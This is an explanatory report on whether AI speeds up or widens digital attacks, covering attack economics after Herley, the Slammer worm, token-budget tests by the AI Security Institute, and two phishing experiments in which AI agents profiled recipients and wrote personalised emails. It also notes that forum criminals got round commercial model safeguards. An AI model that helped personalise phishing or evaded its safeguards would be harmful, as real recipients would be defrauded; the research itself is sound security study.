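# How AI Could Scale Digital Attacks: What Demonstrations Show About Speed and Reach

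## What makes a digital attack fast or far-reaching?

A digital attack, or cyberattack, is an attempt to enter, misuse or disrupt other people's computers, accounts or networks without their permission. Criminals attack for money, intelligence services for secrets, and some individuals for a political cause or for the challenge. Attackers have long automated the repetitive parts of the work and done the rest themselves. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now write a plausible message to a stranger, read program code and operate a computer. Researchers are testing in controlled conditions how much of the attackers' remaining work these models can take over. More than 100 independent experts concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, that criminal groups and attackers linked to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.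 They left open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

Most claims about how AI could change digital attacks concern speed or scale. Each word covers several quantities that can change independently, so a demonstration relevant to one may show little about the others.

### The parts of an attack

Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain sensitive data, such as bank account numbers. The US standards agency NIST defines it as involving a sender who poses as a legitimate business or reputable person. Spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person using information about them, and voice phishing uses phone calls.

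Exploitation means using a flaw in software to make it do something its makers never intended. When the makers learn of a flaw, they normally issue a fix, called a patch, which every owner of the software must then install. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the makers do not know about it, and a one-day once it is public but some owners have not installed the patch.

Either route can give an attacker initial access, the first foothold inside a target's systems. An intrusion is that unauthorised entry and whatever the intruder does next. Exploitation is currently the more common route. Attackers used it to get in in 32% of the intrusions in *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on 2025 investigations by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, compared with 11% for voice phishing and 6% for email phishing. The telecoms company Verizon found a similar share, 31%, in its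 own yearly collection of breaches, as reported in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) divided an attack into four stages in *Common cyber attacks* (2016). In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about the target and looks for weaknesses. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to exploit a weakness, and in the breach stage, they gain unauthorised entry. The last stage, "affect", covers everything the attacker then does to achieve a goal, such as copying documents, redirecting payments or shutting systems down. A persistent attacker may go through the stages several times, and defenders can stop an attack at any of them. Criminals also need to turn their access into money, a step called monetisation.

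### Speed and reach

Time per intrusion is how long one attack takes, from first contact with the target until the attacker achieves their goal. Time to exploit is how long it takes after a software flaw is published for someone to first use it in an attack. Each flaw has only one such time, regardless of how many victims follow, and the measure doesn't apply to attacks that rely on deception alone. Throughput is the number of targets an attacker tries to breach, or does breach, in a given period, including those attacked at the same time.

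An attacker can complete far more attacks in a given period without making any single attack faster. Suppose a fraudster needs ten days of correspondence to win the confidence of one company bookkeeper. Working on one bookkeeper at a time, the fraudster gets through three a month. If software conducts 1,000 such correspondences at once, each still takes ten days, but an average of 100 finish every day. If one bookkeeper in fifty pays, the fraudster has two successes a day. Throughput is the number of attacks under way divided by the time each one takes, so running 1,000 at once raises it a thousandfold. Halving the correspondence to five days, with the fraudster still handling one bookkeeper at a time, would only double it.

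The same case also illustrates reach, which is how many targets, and which kinds, an attacker has the money and labour to attack. A fraudster who must spend ten days on every victim will choose firms with a lot to lose. If each additional correspondence takes almost no money or work, even a village florist becomes a worthwhile target. Reach therefore depends on the per-target cost, which is the money and labour that each additional target requires.

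Published timings need some care because many cover only one part of an intrusion. The table compares figures from Mandiant, from the security company CrowdStrike (2026), and from *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by Kutscher (2026), the vice president who runs Mandiant's consulting arm.

| Figure for 2025 | What it times | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds (median) | From the first foothold to the hand-over of access to a second criminal group | Mandiant |
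| 29 minutes (average) | From the first foothold to the intruder's move onto another machine | CrowdStrike |
| 14 days (median) | How long an intruder is inside before the victim finds out | Mandiant |
| −7 days (estimated mean) | From the release of a fix to the first use of the flaw | Kutscher |

None of the four figures measures throughput. The hand-over time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds because the group that breaks in now often installs the second group's tools during the first infection. The drop reflects a closer business arrangement between criminals and is little evidence of how quickly anyone works inside the network. The time to discovery rose from 11 days, an increase Mandiant attributes largely to espionage and to North Korean operatives in remote IT jobs, who try to stay hidden and whose cases had a median of 122 days. The negative figure in the last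 row means attackers were using flaws, on average, a week before a fix existed.

### The Slammer worm

Attacks with very high throughput predate AI. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Slammer, the fastest worm seen up to that time, appeared on 25 January 2003. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread from traffic that reached monitored and unused parts of the internet. They found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 machines in total.

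The team's earlier technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), reports that during the first minute each infected machine infected others at a rate of about seven per minute, so the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. At that rate, the worm would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in a little over sixteen doublings, or less than two and a half minutes. The actual spread was slower for two reasons. Slammer tried internet addresses at random, so more and more of its attempts reached machines that were already infected or immune. After about three minutes it was also making 55 million attempts a second, and parts of the network could not carry them all.

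The number of machines infected by Code Red, a worm of July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. Both Code Red and Slammer chose addresses at random, but Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, whereas Slammer could send a complete copy of itself in one short transmission and move on. Although Code Red spread more slowly, it infected far more machines, over 359,000, because more machines had the flaw it used.

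Slammer's time to exploit, by contrast, was unremarkable. A researcher discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft issued a fix before the flaw became public, so owners of the affected database software had months to install it. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour of its release, which is quick for a human response, but by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could act against a worm of this kind.

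They also concluded that faster worms made less popular software worth attacking. Attackers had tended to ignore software that ran on fewer than about 20,000 machines, because a random search would so rarely find one. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

Slammer could not treat one machine differently from another. The entire program was 376 bytes long, and all it did on any machine was send out more copies of itself. It carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, and the cancelled flights and failed cash machines were side effects of the flood of traffic. Its author had also made two programming mistakes in the routine that generated addresses. Every copy inherited both, so any single copy could search only part of the internet.

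### Work that differs from target to target

A thief inside a company's network has to work out which machines hold anything valuable and whose account can approve a payment. The answers vary from one company to the next, and a fixed program can't find them. The NCSC distinguishes un-targeted attacks, such as mass phishing, which go after as many people or devices as possible regardless of who they are, from targeted attacks, which an attacker tailors to one organisation's systems, procedures and staff. The groundwork for a targeted attack can take months.

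Many digital crimes combine automated and manual work. Some of the groups that Mandiant tracks specialise in gaining access to many organisations through high-volume, opportunistic attacks, often with no live operator. They pass that access to other groups, whose members work by hand inside the chosen network. Automation handles the steps that are the same for every target, and people take over when decisions are needed. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that attacks requiring effort on each target do not scale. AI might make some of those decisions, which would allow a large campaign to treat targets differently.

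### Agents and token budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers make it act by connecting it to software tools and running it in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as running a command. A program carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. An AI model that works this way over many steps toward a goal is called an agent. People may supervise it closely or hardly at all.

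Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are often a little shorter than a word. A test's token budget is the number of tokens an agent may process on a task before the testers stop it, which roughly measures how much computation the agent may use. Testers set a limit to keep experiments affordable and comparable. Until recently, the exact limit made little difference because agents tended to get stuck early, and more tokens didn't help.

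For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular gave models released up to November 2025 far larger token budgets than usual. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In the institute's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling.

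A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget, since a low score may reflect a tight limit more than a weak model. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average, and always less than $60. Irregular proposes dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 a run, an agent that succeeds once in five attempts costs $50 per success. The institute ran enough attempts to show the upward trend, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

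### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest test of an agent is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string, the "flag". Grading is automatic, and testers can rank the puzzles from beginner to expert, which makes them good for comparing models over time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents a test suite, objects that finding flags does not resemble a realistic attack. Even the expert puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion may need dozens of steps in the right order.

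Cyber ranges address that weakness. A range is a simulated computer network, built for practising or testing attacks, in which an agent has to connect many steps across several machines. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a range from the AI Security Institute that imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that the sequence would take a person 20 hours. Its ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because they have no active defenders, lack common protective software, and do not penalise an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. A range also presents only one network at a time, so any throughput figure based on it is an extrapolation.

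AI performance in tests often overstates practical usefulness, a pattern the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". An undefended cyber range makes an AI look more capable than it would be in a real attack, while a small token budget makes it look less capable, and both errors can occur in the same experiment.

Phishing depends on how people react, so researchers have to test it on people. They send harmless imitations of phishing messages and record the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link. NIST, for instance, studies how employees behave during training exercises at work, as it explains on its research page *Phishing*. Such experiments capture real inattention and suspicion, which no simulated network can. However, they measure only clicks, and some people who click would not go on to give a criminal a password or a payment.

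Field reports describe real attacks on defenders who were trying to stop them. Mandiant's figures draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025, but they cover only the cases that came to Mandiant, which, like CrowdStrike, sells protection against the threats it describes. Official surveys cover more organisations in less detail. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses and 28% of charities reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. The survey includes only incidents that an organisation noticed and was willing to mention, so the true share may well be higher. Field evidence is also weak on whether attackers used AI, because an investigator who recovers a fraudulent email often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

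## Why has human effort limited attacks, and what could AI change?

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010. Many neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seem to have been harmed in any one year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft argues that most people escape because robbing them would cost more than it would bring in. If he is right, the cost of human labour has protected many careless people, and cheap machine labour could remove some of that protection.

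### An attack has to pay on average

Herley begins with a condition that any criminal business must meet. Let G be what an attacker gains from a target, E{G} the average gain, and C the average cost of an attack. The business can last only if

E{G} − C > 0.

The average gain counts every target attacked, including the many who yield nothing. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, as well as the break-in itself. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 Microsoft technical report, notes, for example, that knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

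Herley argues that cost is the main limit on attackers, even though programs do so much of the work. If attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack everyone all the time, and we would have to explain why there is so little spam. A script that finds dozens of victims today may find none tomorrow, and someone has to pay for the equipment behind it.

For reach, what matters is how the total cost grows with the number of targets, N. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost:

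C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N).

Mass phishing meets this condition. Once an attacker has the infrastructure, ten million emails cost hardly more to send than five million, to take an example from Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. Worms such as Slammer meet it too. Herley calls all other attacks non-scalable, and their cost rises in proportion to the number of targets:

C(N) ∝ N.

Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable because someone has to research each recipient and write a message based on what they find. Such a message may work far more often than one addressed to "Dear Paypal customer", but the second thousand messages take as much labour as the first. Some frauds are scalable only at first. In the scam where a Nigerian prince offers a fortune, the fraudster sends a mass mailing and then has to work on each person who replies.

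Attackers who work by hand reach far fewer people, so they need more money from each. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 conference paper, Herley explains that this works only where wealth is visible and concentrated among a few people. Fewer than 2% of people in the United States had above-average wealth, and a targeted attacker does better by ignoring the rest.

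All of this applies to people who attack for money. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's documents doesn't need to profit from them, so the cost of labour limits it much less.

### Finding someone worth attacking

A wealthy person can be a poor target, for instance if they recognise the fraud or their bank reverses the payment. Herley calls a target viable if an attack on them would succeed and earn more than an average attack costs. The attacker can't observe viability in advance and has to guess from visible signs such as a person's address or occupation.

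Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target, and the attacker must succeed in 1 attack out of 20 to make a profit. By Herley's formula, the signs the attacker uses to choose targets must be about 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. That figure is the required success rate (1/20) divided by the share of viable targets (1/10,000).

If a population of one million contains 100 viable targets, and half of them display a sign the attacker can look for, the sign leads the attacker to 50 of them. If one success pays for 20 attacks, those 50 successes pay for 1,000 attacks, so at most 950 can fall on the other 999,900 people. The sign can therefore appear in only about one in 1,050 of those people, which makes it 526 times as common among viable targets. Herley's formula approximates this ratio. The attacker still misses the 50 viable targets who don't display the sign.

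Few real tests come close. Herley compares the task with screening for breast cancer, where a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women who have the disease as among women who do not. For the decision to remove an appendix, the equivalent figure is 7.8. Doctors reached those figures after decades of work and millions of cases, whereas criminals have to find many victims before they can learn what victims have in common. The task also gets harder quickly as viable targets become rarer. In the magazine version of the paper, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley notes that a tenfold drop in the density of viable targets generally cuts the attacker's return more than tenfold.

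By the same formula, if automation cut the cost of each attack to a hundredth, the attacker could break even on one success in 2,000 instead of one in 20, and the required ratio would fall from 500 to 5. Surgeons achieve a higher ratio than that with appendicitis. If one success in 10,000 were enough to break even, the attacker could attack everybody without selecting targets.

### A worked example

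A hypothetical fraud has 1,000 targets and a fixed cost of 1,000, in any currency, for preparation and equipment. One target in a hundred falls for it and loses 200, so the fraud brings in 2,000 whether a person or an AI does the work.

If people do the work at 50 per target, the fraud costs 51,000 in total and loses 49,000. If software does it at 0.50 per target, the fraud costs 1,500 and makes a profit of 500. In Herley's terms, the average gain per target is 2 in both cases, while the average cost is 51 by hand and 1.50 with software.

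Expanding the manual fraud increases its losses, because each additional target costs 50 and brings in 2. The automated version earns 1.50 on each additional target. With 10,000 targets, it would gain 14,000 if people kept falling for it at the same rate.

That condition matters a great deal, as the results for 1,000 targets show.

| Share of targets who pay 200 | Income | Result by hand | Result with software |
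|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | −50,000 | −500 |
| 0.75% | 1,500 | −49,500 | 0 |
| 1% | 2,000 | −49,000 | +500 |
| 2% | 4,000 | −47,000 | +2,500 |

With software, the attacker's profit disappears if the success rate falls from 1% to 0.75%, or if the average payment falls from 200 to 150. To break even by hand, the attacker would need more than a quarter of targets to pay or, at a 1% success rate, much richer victims who each lost 5,100.

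The automated fraud still doesn't fully meet Herley's definition of a scalable attack. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 targets raises its cost by only a third, from 1,500 to 2,000. At 100,000 targets, however, the fixed cost hardly matters, and doubling the number of targets nearly doubles the total cost. An attacker who pays for a model's work on each target still has a small cost per target. The text of a single email can cost very little, between $0.002 and $0.004 in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026). Defenders can try to raise such costs again. Herley mentions an old proposal to put a small charge on every email, which would hardly affect ordinary correspondents but would make mass mailings expensive.

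### Joining breadth to depth

Well before chatbots were in general use, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would reduce the effort that attacks require. The paper drew on a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and looked about five years ahead. It predicted that AI would ease the trade-off between scale and effectiveness that separates mass phishing from spear phishing. Attackers might not need to speak the victim's language. More people would be able to carry out targeted attacks, and at a higher rate, and some targets that had not been worth the effort would become worthwhile.

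The forecast applied only if defenders failed to develop adequate protection. It was also based mainly on reasoning and invented scenarios, because the recent advances the group could cite were in areas such as image recognition and game playing. No system at the time could research a stranger and then hold a conversation with them.

By May 2025 such systems existed, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, made the economic case for what criminals could do with them. (LLM stands for large language model.) They divide attackers into those who seek depth, by putting great effort into one valuable target such as a bank, and those who seek breadth, by doing the same simple thing to millions. Almost nobody can do both, which is why ordinary people rarely face a skilled attacker who has studied them personally. The group expects language models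 to change that. They use a deliberately simple equation:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack.

The last term explains why attackers neglect software that few people use. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. An attacker has to understand how a program works to find a flaw in it, and that takes about the same effort however many people use it. The group estimates that if the up-front cost is even $1,000, an attacker needs several thousand potential victims to expect any profit. Honest researchers also have little reason to look at such programs, because small projects seldom pay rewards and often have nobody to take reports of flaws. Simple mistakes can therefore survive for years. A model that found these mistakes cheaply would make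 many of these programs worth attacking, much as Slammer's speed did for less popular software.

They also argue that AI could raise the profit per victim. Ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until they pay, attacks every victim the same way because its makers can't prepare for a million different computers. It fails against people who have good backups. A language model could read what is on each machine and judge what that victim would pay most to protect. Human criminals can already do this for one rich company, but paying someone to read every ordinary person's files would cost more than it earned.

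Carlini and colleagues add that criminals can tolerate unreliable models. They argue that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the potential value. This understates the loss when margins are thin. In the worked example, losing a tenth of the successes would cut income from 2,000 to 1,800 and profit from 500 to 300, a fall of 40%. Failed attempts may also alert the victim.

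### Searching half a million emails

The group tested how well language models find valuable information in about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. They compared the models with conventional software that companies use to detect leaks of sensitive data. This software found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct.

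The gap was much wider in some other languages. The team translated a sample of 1,000 documents, half of them containing passwords, into several languages and repeated the comparison. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional software found only 21 passwords. The number the model found varied by no more than 6% between languages. A criminal group could therefore search the files of victims whose language none of its members can read, which fits the 2018 forecast.

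The improvement raised the cost of processing the whole collection from $1.50 with conventional software to roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a language model was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40, assuming that a person could discard the false finds at no cost.

They warn against reading much into the absolute numbers, since the emails are more than twenty years old and people share passwords by email far less often today. The comparison between the tools is more informative, but it measures only how well a program finds passwords. An attacker would still have to make money from them.

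The password figures also overstate the experiment's support for the idea of treating each victim individually, because recognising a password takes much less understanding than judging what matters to someone. When the team asked models to work out from whole mailboxes how people were related, only the most capable model they tried did so reliably, and running it on the full collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

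Carlini and colleagues described some of their attacks as still too expensive for wide use and based their forecast on falling prices. A small model they tested was more accurate at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of that model's launch price. Another hundredfold drop would make the password search cheaper than the conventional software. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) reports that the price of a million output tokens from OpenAI's reasoning models fell from $60 to $8 within five months. But the cost of an entire attack may fall more slowly than the price of a token, because agents use many more tokens on harder tasks.

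### Turning access into money

Easier break-ins help criminals only if they can make money from the access. Herley thinks this is much harder than most people assume, and the trade in stolen bank passwords is the clearest example. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible route, often without knowing that they are helping a thief. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. The supply of mules, rather than passwords, therefore limits how much thieves can steal. This would explain why stolen account details reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

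Other kinds of access were worth even less. Criminals could sell control of a thousand infected computers in rich countries for around $100 to $180, or less than 20 cents each. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

In the worked example, the profit of 500 comes from ten victims, so the automated fraud would make a loss if collecting the money took more than 50 per victim in labour or fees. Better software for the earlier steps could save at most their current cost of 0.50 per target.

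*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) also describes the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. The researchers studied 97,895 discussion threads on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later extended the collection to July 2026. They found almost no discussion of AI agents that could take over the boring work for attacks such as running networks of hijacked machines. From January 2026, forum members adopted AI coding tools in large numbers, and many announced that they had finished a project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

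The forums provide evidence about small-time crime. Hughes and colleagues did not study organised crime groups or states, and they note that established operators may use agents without discussing it in public. But they argue that if the tools worked well, a market in such services, or at least a set of shared guides, would probably have appeared by now.

Ransomware gangs avoid the mule problem by taking payment in cryptocurrency, but they still depend on victims agreeing to pay. The research company Chainalysis found that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis had traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million as it identified more. Its 2024 total had similarly grown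 from $813 million to $892 million. The gangs' total income therefore stayed roughly the same, while their income per claimed attack fell by about a third.

The price of access to victims on criminal markets fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026). These figures do not separate the effect of AI from other changes, and weaker demand could also have lowered the price. Still, they suggest that a shortage of access was not what limited ransomware gangs' income.

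### Competition between attackers

If AI makes a fraud profitable, other criminals can copy it. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in open waters. Anyone can join in, and the stock recovers slowly because stolen money is no longer there for the next phisher and victims become more careful. New phishers keep arriving until an hour of phishing earns them, on average, no more than they could make elsewhere.

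In this model, a cheaper method rewards those who adopt it first, but only until others follow and total effort rises so far that returns fall to the new, lower cost. As Herley put it in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". Suppose that with E units of effort, phishers as a group can take E × (10 − E) per month without exhausting the supply of victims. The average return on a unit of effort is then 10 − E. If a unit costs 4, phishers keep joining until total effort reaches 6, and together they take 24. If automation lowers the cost to 2, total effort grows to 8, but the total take falls to 16.

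The result depends on where the market starts. If a unit of effort costs 8 at first, only 2 units are worthwhile and the total take is 16. Lowering the cost to 4 then raises the take to 24. Mass phishing was already crowded in 2008, so the pessimistic outlook for phishers was reasonable. By contrast, labour costs have kept almost everyone out of carefully researched fraud against people of modest means, so cheap AI could increase criminals' total income there for some time before competition reduces it. The model counts only the money criminals take, not the time and worry that additional attempts cause everyone else.

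Hughes and colleagues saw signs of crowding in the frauds where criminals had adopted AI most readily. People who filled websites with machine-written text to earn advertising money complained of falling returns and responded by producing more. In romance fraud, forum members thought potential victims had grown warier of automated conversation, and that some had turned to chatbots for company instead. Some members advised going back to giving victims personal attention from a human and charging more for it.

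### Mass attacks are easy to notice

An attack on millions of people is hard to keep secret. Herley regards this visibility as a severe constraint on scalable attacks because it alerts both defenders and rival criminals. For example, a filter that recognises one copy of a mass email can block all the others.

Language models weaken this defence by writing every message differently. Hughes and colleagues note that defenders rely heavily on recognising repeated patterns, and they found good evidence that forum members were using AI to disguise automated activity as human. But people running large numbers of fake accounts still do considerable manual work to avoid bans. A campaign can also be detected even when every message is different, because the messages may all lead to the same website or bank account.

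An attacker who rents a model also becomes visible to the company that runs it. Hughes and colleagues found that the safeguards on commercial models, though people could get round them, added enough cost and inconvenience to hold back large-scale criminal use. After 2024, forum members complained that it was hard to find a workaround that lasted more than a week. Attackers avoid this visibility when they run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines.

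## Can AI personalise phishing for thousands of people, and does it work?

Years before ChatGPT, researchers were trying to automate the work that led Herley to class spear phishing as non-scalable. In 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully demonstrated a neural network that wrote Twitter posts to individual users, based on what each had posted. In 2023 Julian Hazell used language models to write emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages, for a few cents per email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues point out in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* that Hazell never sent the emails, so the exercise showed what personalisation costs but not whether it works.

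Later experiments sent machine-written phishing emails, in one case to 36,699 people, but everyone received text from a fixed template. Two teams have since sent emails that a model wrote individually for each recipient. The click rate was 54% in one experiment and 10% in the other.

### An experiment with 101 volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. (The results date from 2024, and a preprint appeared that November.) The volunteers said where and in what field they worked or studied, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that anyone would record their clicks.

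The team randomly split the volunteers into four groups. The control group got a lightly adapted spam message about a research workshop with a fee. The second group got an email written by human experts, inviting the reader to join a research project at a well-known university before a deadline. For the other two groups, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o looked up each person online, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on what it found. One of these groups got the emails unchanged. For the other group, two of the researchers could correct the emails before sending them.

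The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true rate plausibly lies.

| Email | Clicked | Click-through rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human review | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

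The AI emails beat the spam by far more than chance would explain. The finding that AI performed "on par" with human experts is much weaker, because with groups this small, either could be ahead by more than 25 percentage points. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake also made the link run on over the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who saw the email as the experts intended. That difference may also be due to chance, but it shows how few people the experts' 54% click rate is based on.

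An earlier experiment by Heiding and a partly different team, with 112 participants, recorded click rates of up to 44% for AI-written emails and up to 79% for human-written ones. The 35-point gap had closed by 2024, mostly because the click rate for human-written emails fell. The two experiments used different messages and volunteers, so they are a poor measure of how fast AI improved.

### What the comparison with spam leaves open

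The control email was a weak baseline. The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it, but it still asked for money. The AI emails were better written, made more attractive offers and drew on research into the recipient. The increase from 12% to 54% reflects all of these differences together.

The individual research may have added little. Everyone in the human experts' group received the same email, which the experts had aimed at university people in general, and it did as well as emails that mentioned a reader's own projects. Of the people who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said the personal content had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. But Heiding and colleagues sorted these answers informally, and they did not test an email that an expert had researched and written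 for one person.

The way participants were recruited probably raised all four rates. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails, and many students hope to be invited to join a research project. The volunteers had also given their workplace and field of study, which made the agent's search easier, especially for people with common names. By the researchers' own grading, the agent produced an accurate and sufficient profile in 88% of cases, found the right person but little useful information in 8%, and described the wrong person in 4%.

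The savings in labour are clearer than the effect on clicks. Doing the work by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, while reviewing and correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds. Reviewers changed the wording in 48% of the emails, usually only slightly, and the background research in 8%. Without review, the AI emails cost about four cents each in fees to model providers.

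### What a click would have to be worth

Heiding and colleagues estimated an attacker's income per email by multiplying three quantities:

income per email = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money × money per success.

The researchers measured only how often people clicked. They used an industry estimate of $136 for the money taken from each victim. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to a successful scam, so they used the rates at which clicks on ordinary marketing turn into sales. Those rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%.

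At the median, an AI email brings in 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. The experts' email brings in almost the same amount, but in the model it takes 30 minutes of work, while the AI email takes one minute. Net of the global average wage of $2.25 an hour for the attacker's time, AI phishing makes $98 an hour and expert phishing makes $1.20. This difference in working time produces the team's headline finding that AI can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Such ratios are unstable because the manual attacks make so little. At the lowest conversion rate, even an attacker using AI would earn more in an average American job.

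The calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so it probably overestimates the profit, as the team acknowledges. In an hour, the AI attacker sends 60 emails and gets about 32 clicks, but less than one payment. If collecting each payment took five hours, the profit would fall from $98 to about $19 an hour.

The attacker also has to build the system first, which the researchers estimate costs $16,120, based on their own 260 hours of work. An attacker paying the global average wage would recover that sum after 9,878 emails at the median conversion rate, 2,832 at the highest rate, and 45,860 at the lowest.

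### An experiment with 7,700 employees

Czybik and colleagues tested personalisation on the staff of a German university, TU Braunschweig, as part of its regular phishing training. They presented the results at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. The exercise included 7,741 employees, and nobody could opt out. A week before the first emails, everyone received a notice that phishing training was coming, with links to training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious.

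The team gave its software only an email address for each person. A program searched the web for the address and downloaded the first five results. Open-weight models on the team's own computer then extracted the relevant facts, wrote a profile, chose a plausible invented sender and composed the email. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content.

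The search found public information on 4,010 employees, 52% of the total. This method could only send generic emails to the rest. The team randomly selected 100 of the 4,010 to receive emails handwritten by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing. The researcher used the same kind of information as the software and had five minutes to read and two to write.

A human wrote one of the two generic emails, a password-reset message based on the university's earlier training, and GPT-4o wrote the other, a survey invitation. Some people with public information also received these emails, for comparison.

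| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues calculated the 10.0% click rate for AI-personalised emails from the number sent, but their other rates from the number delivered. This inconsistency hardly affects the result. Having AI write a generic email made no detectable difference to clicks, while personalisation clearly increased them.

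The human did best by a wide margin. With only 99 emails, the true rate could be between about 17% and 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate. One skilled writer wrote all 99, so the result cannot show how well a typical criminal would do.

### What the published multiples compare

Summaries of this experiment give the benefit of personalisation as 2.4 or 2.74, and the number 2.4 has two different meanings.

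| Comparison | Rates | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All personalised emails, including the 99 by a human, against all generic ones | 10.8% and 3.9% | 2.74 |
| AI-personalised against human-written generic | 10.0% and 4.1% | 2.4 |
| Human-personalised against AI-personalised | 24.2% and 10.0% | 2.4 |
| AI-personalised against generic, only among people with public information | 10.4% and 5.9% | 1.8 |

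Czybik and colleagues use 2.74 for the gain from personalisation and 2.4 for the human's lead over the AI. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, reports that AI-personalised emails had 2.4 times the click rate of generic ones. That figure fits the comparison with the human-written generic email.

The last row is the fairest test of personalisation. Most generic emails went to people the search had found nothing about, who clicked on only 3.6% of them. People with public information clicked on 5.9% of the same generic emails. The larger multiples therefore partly reflect differences between the recipients as well as the effect of the message. The 5.9% is based on only 32 people who clicked, so the true multiple could be anything from about 1.25 to 2.5.

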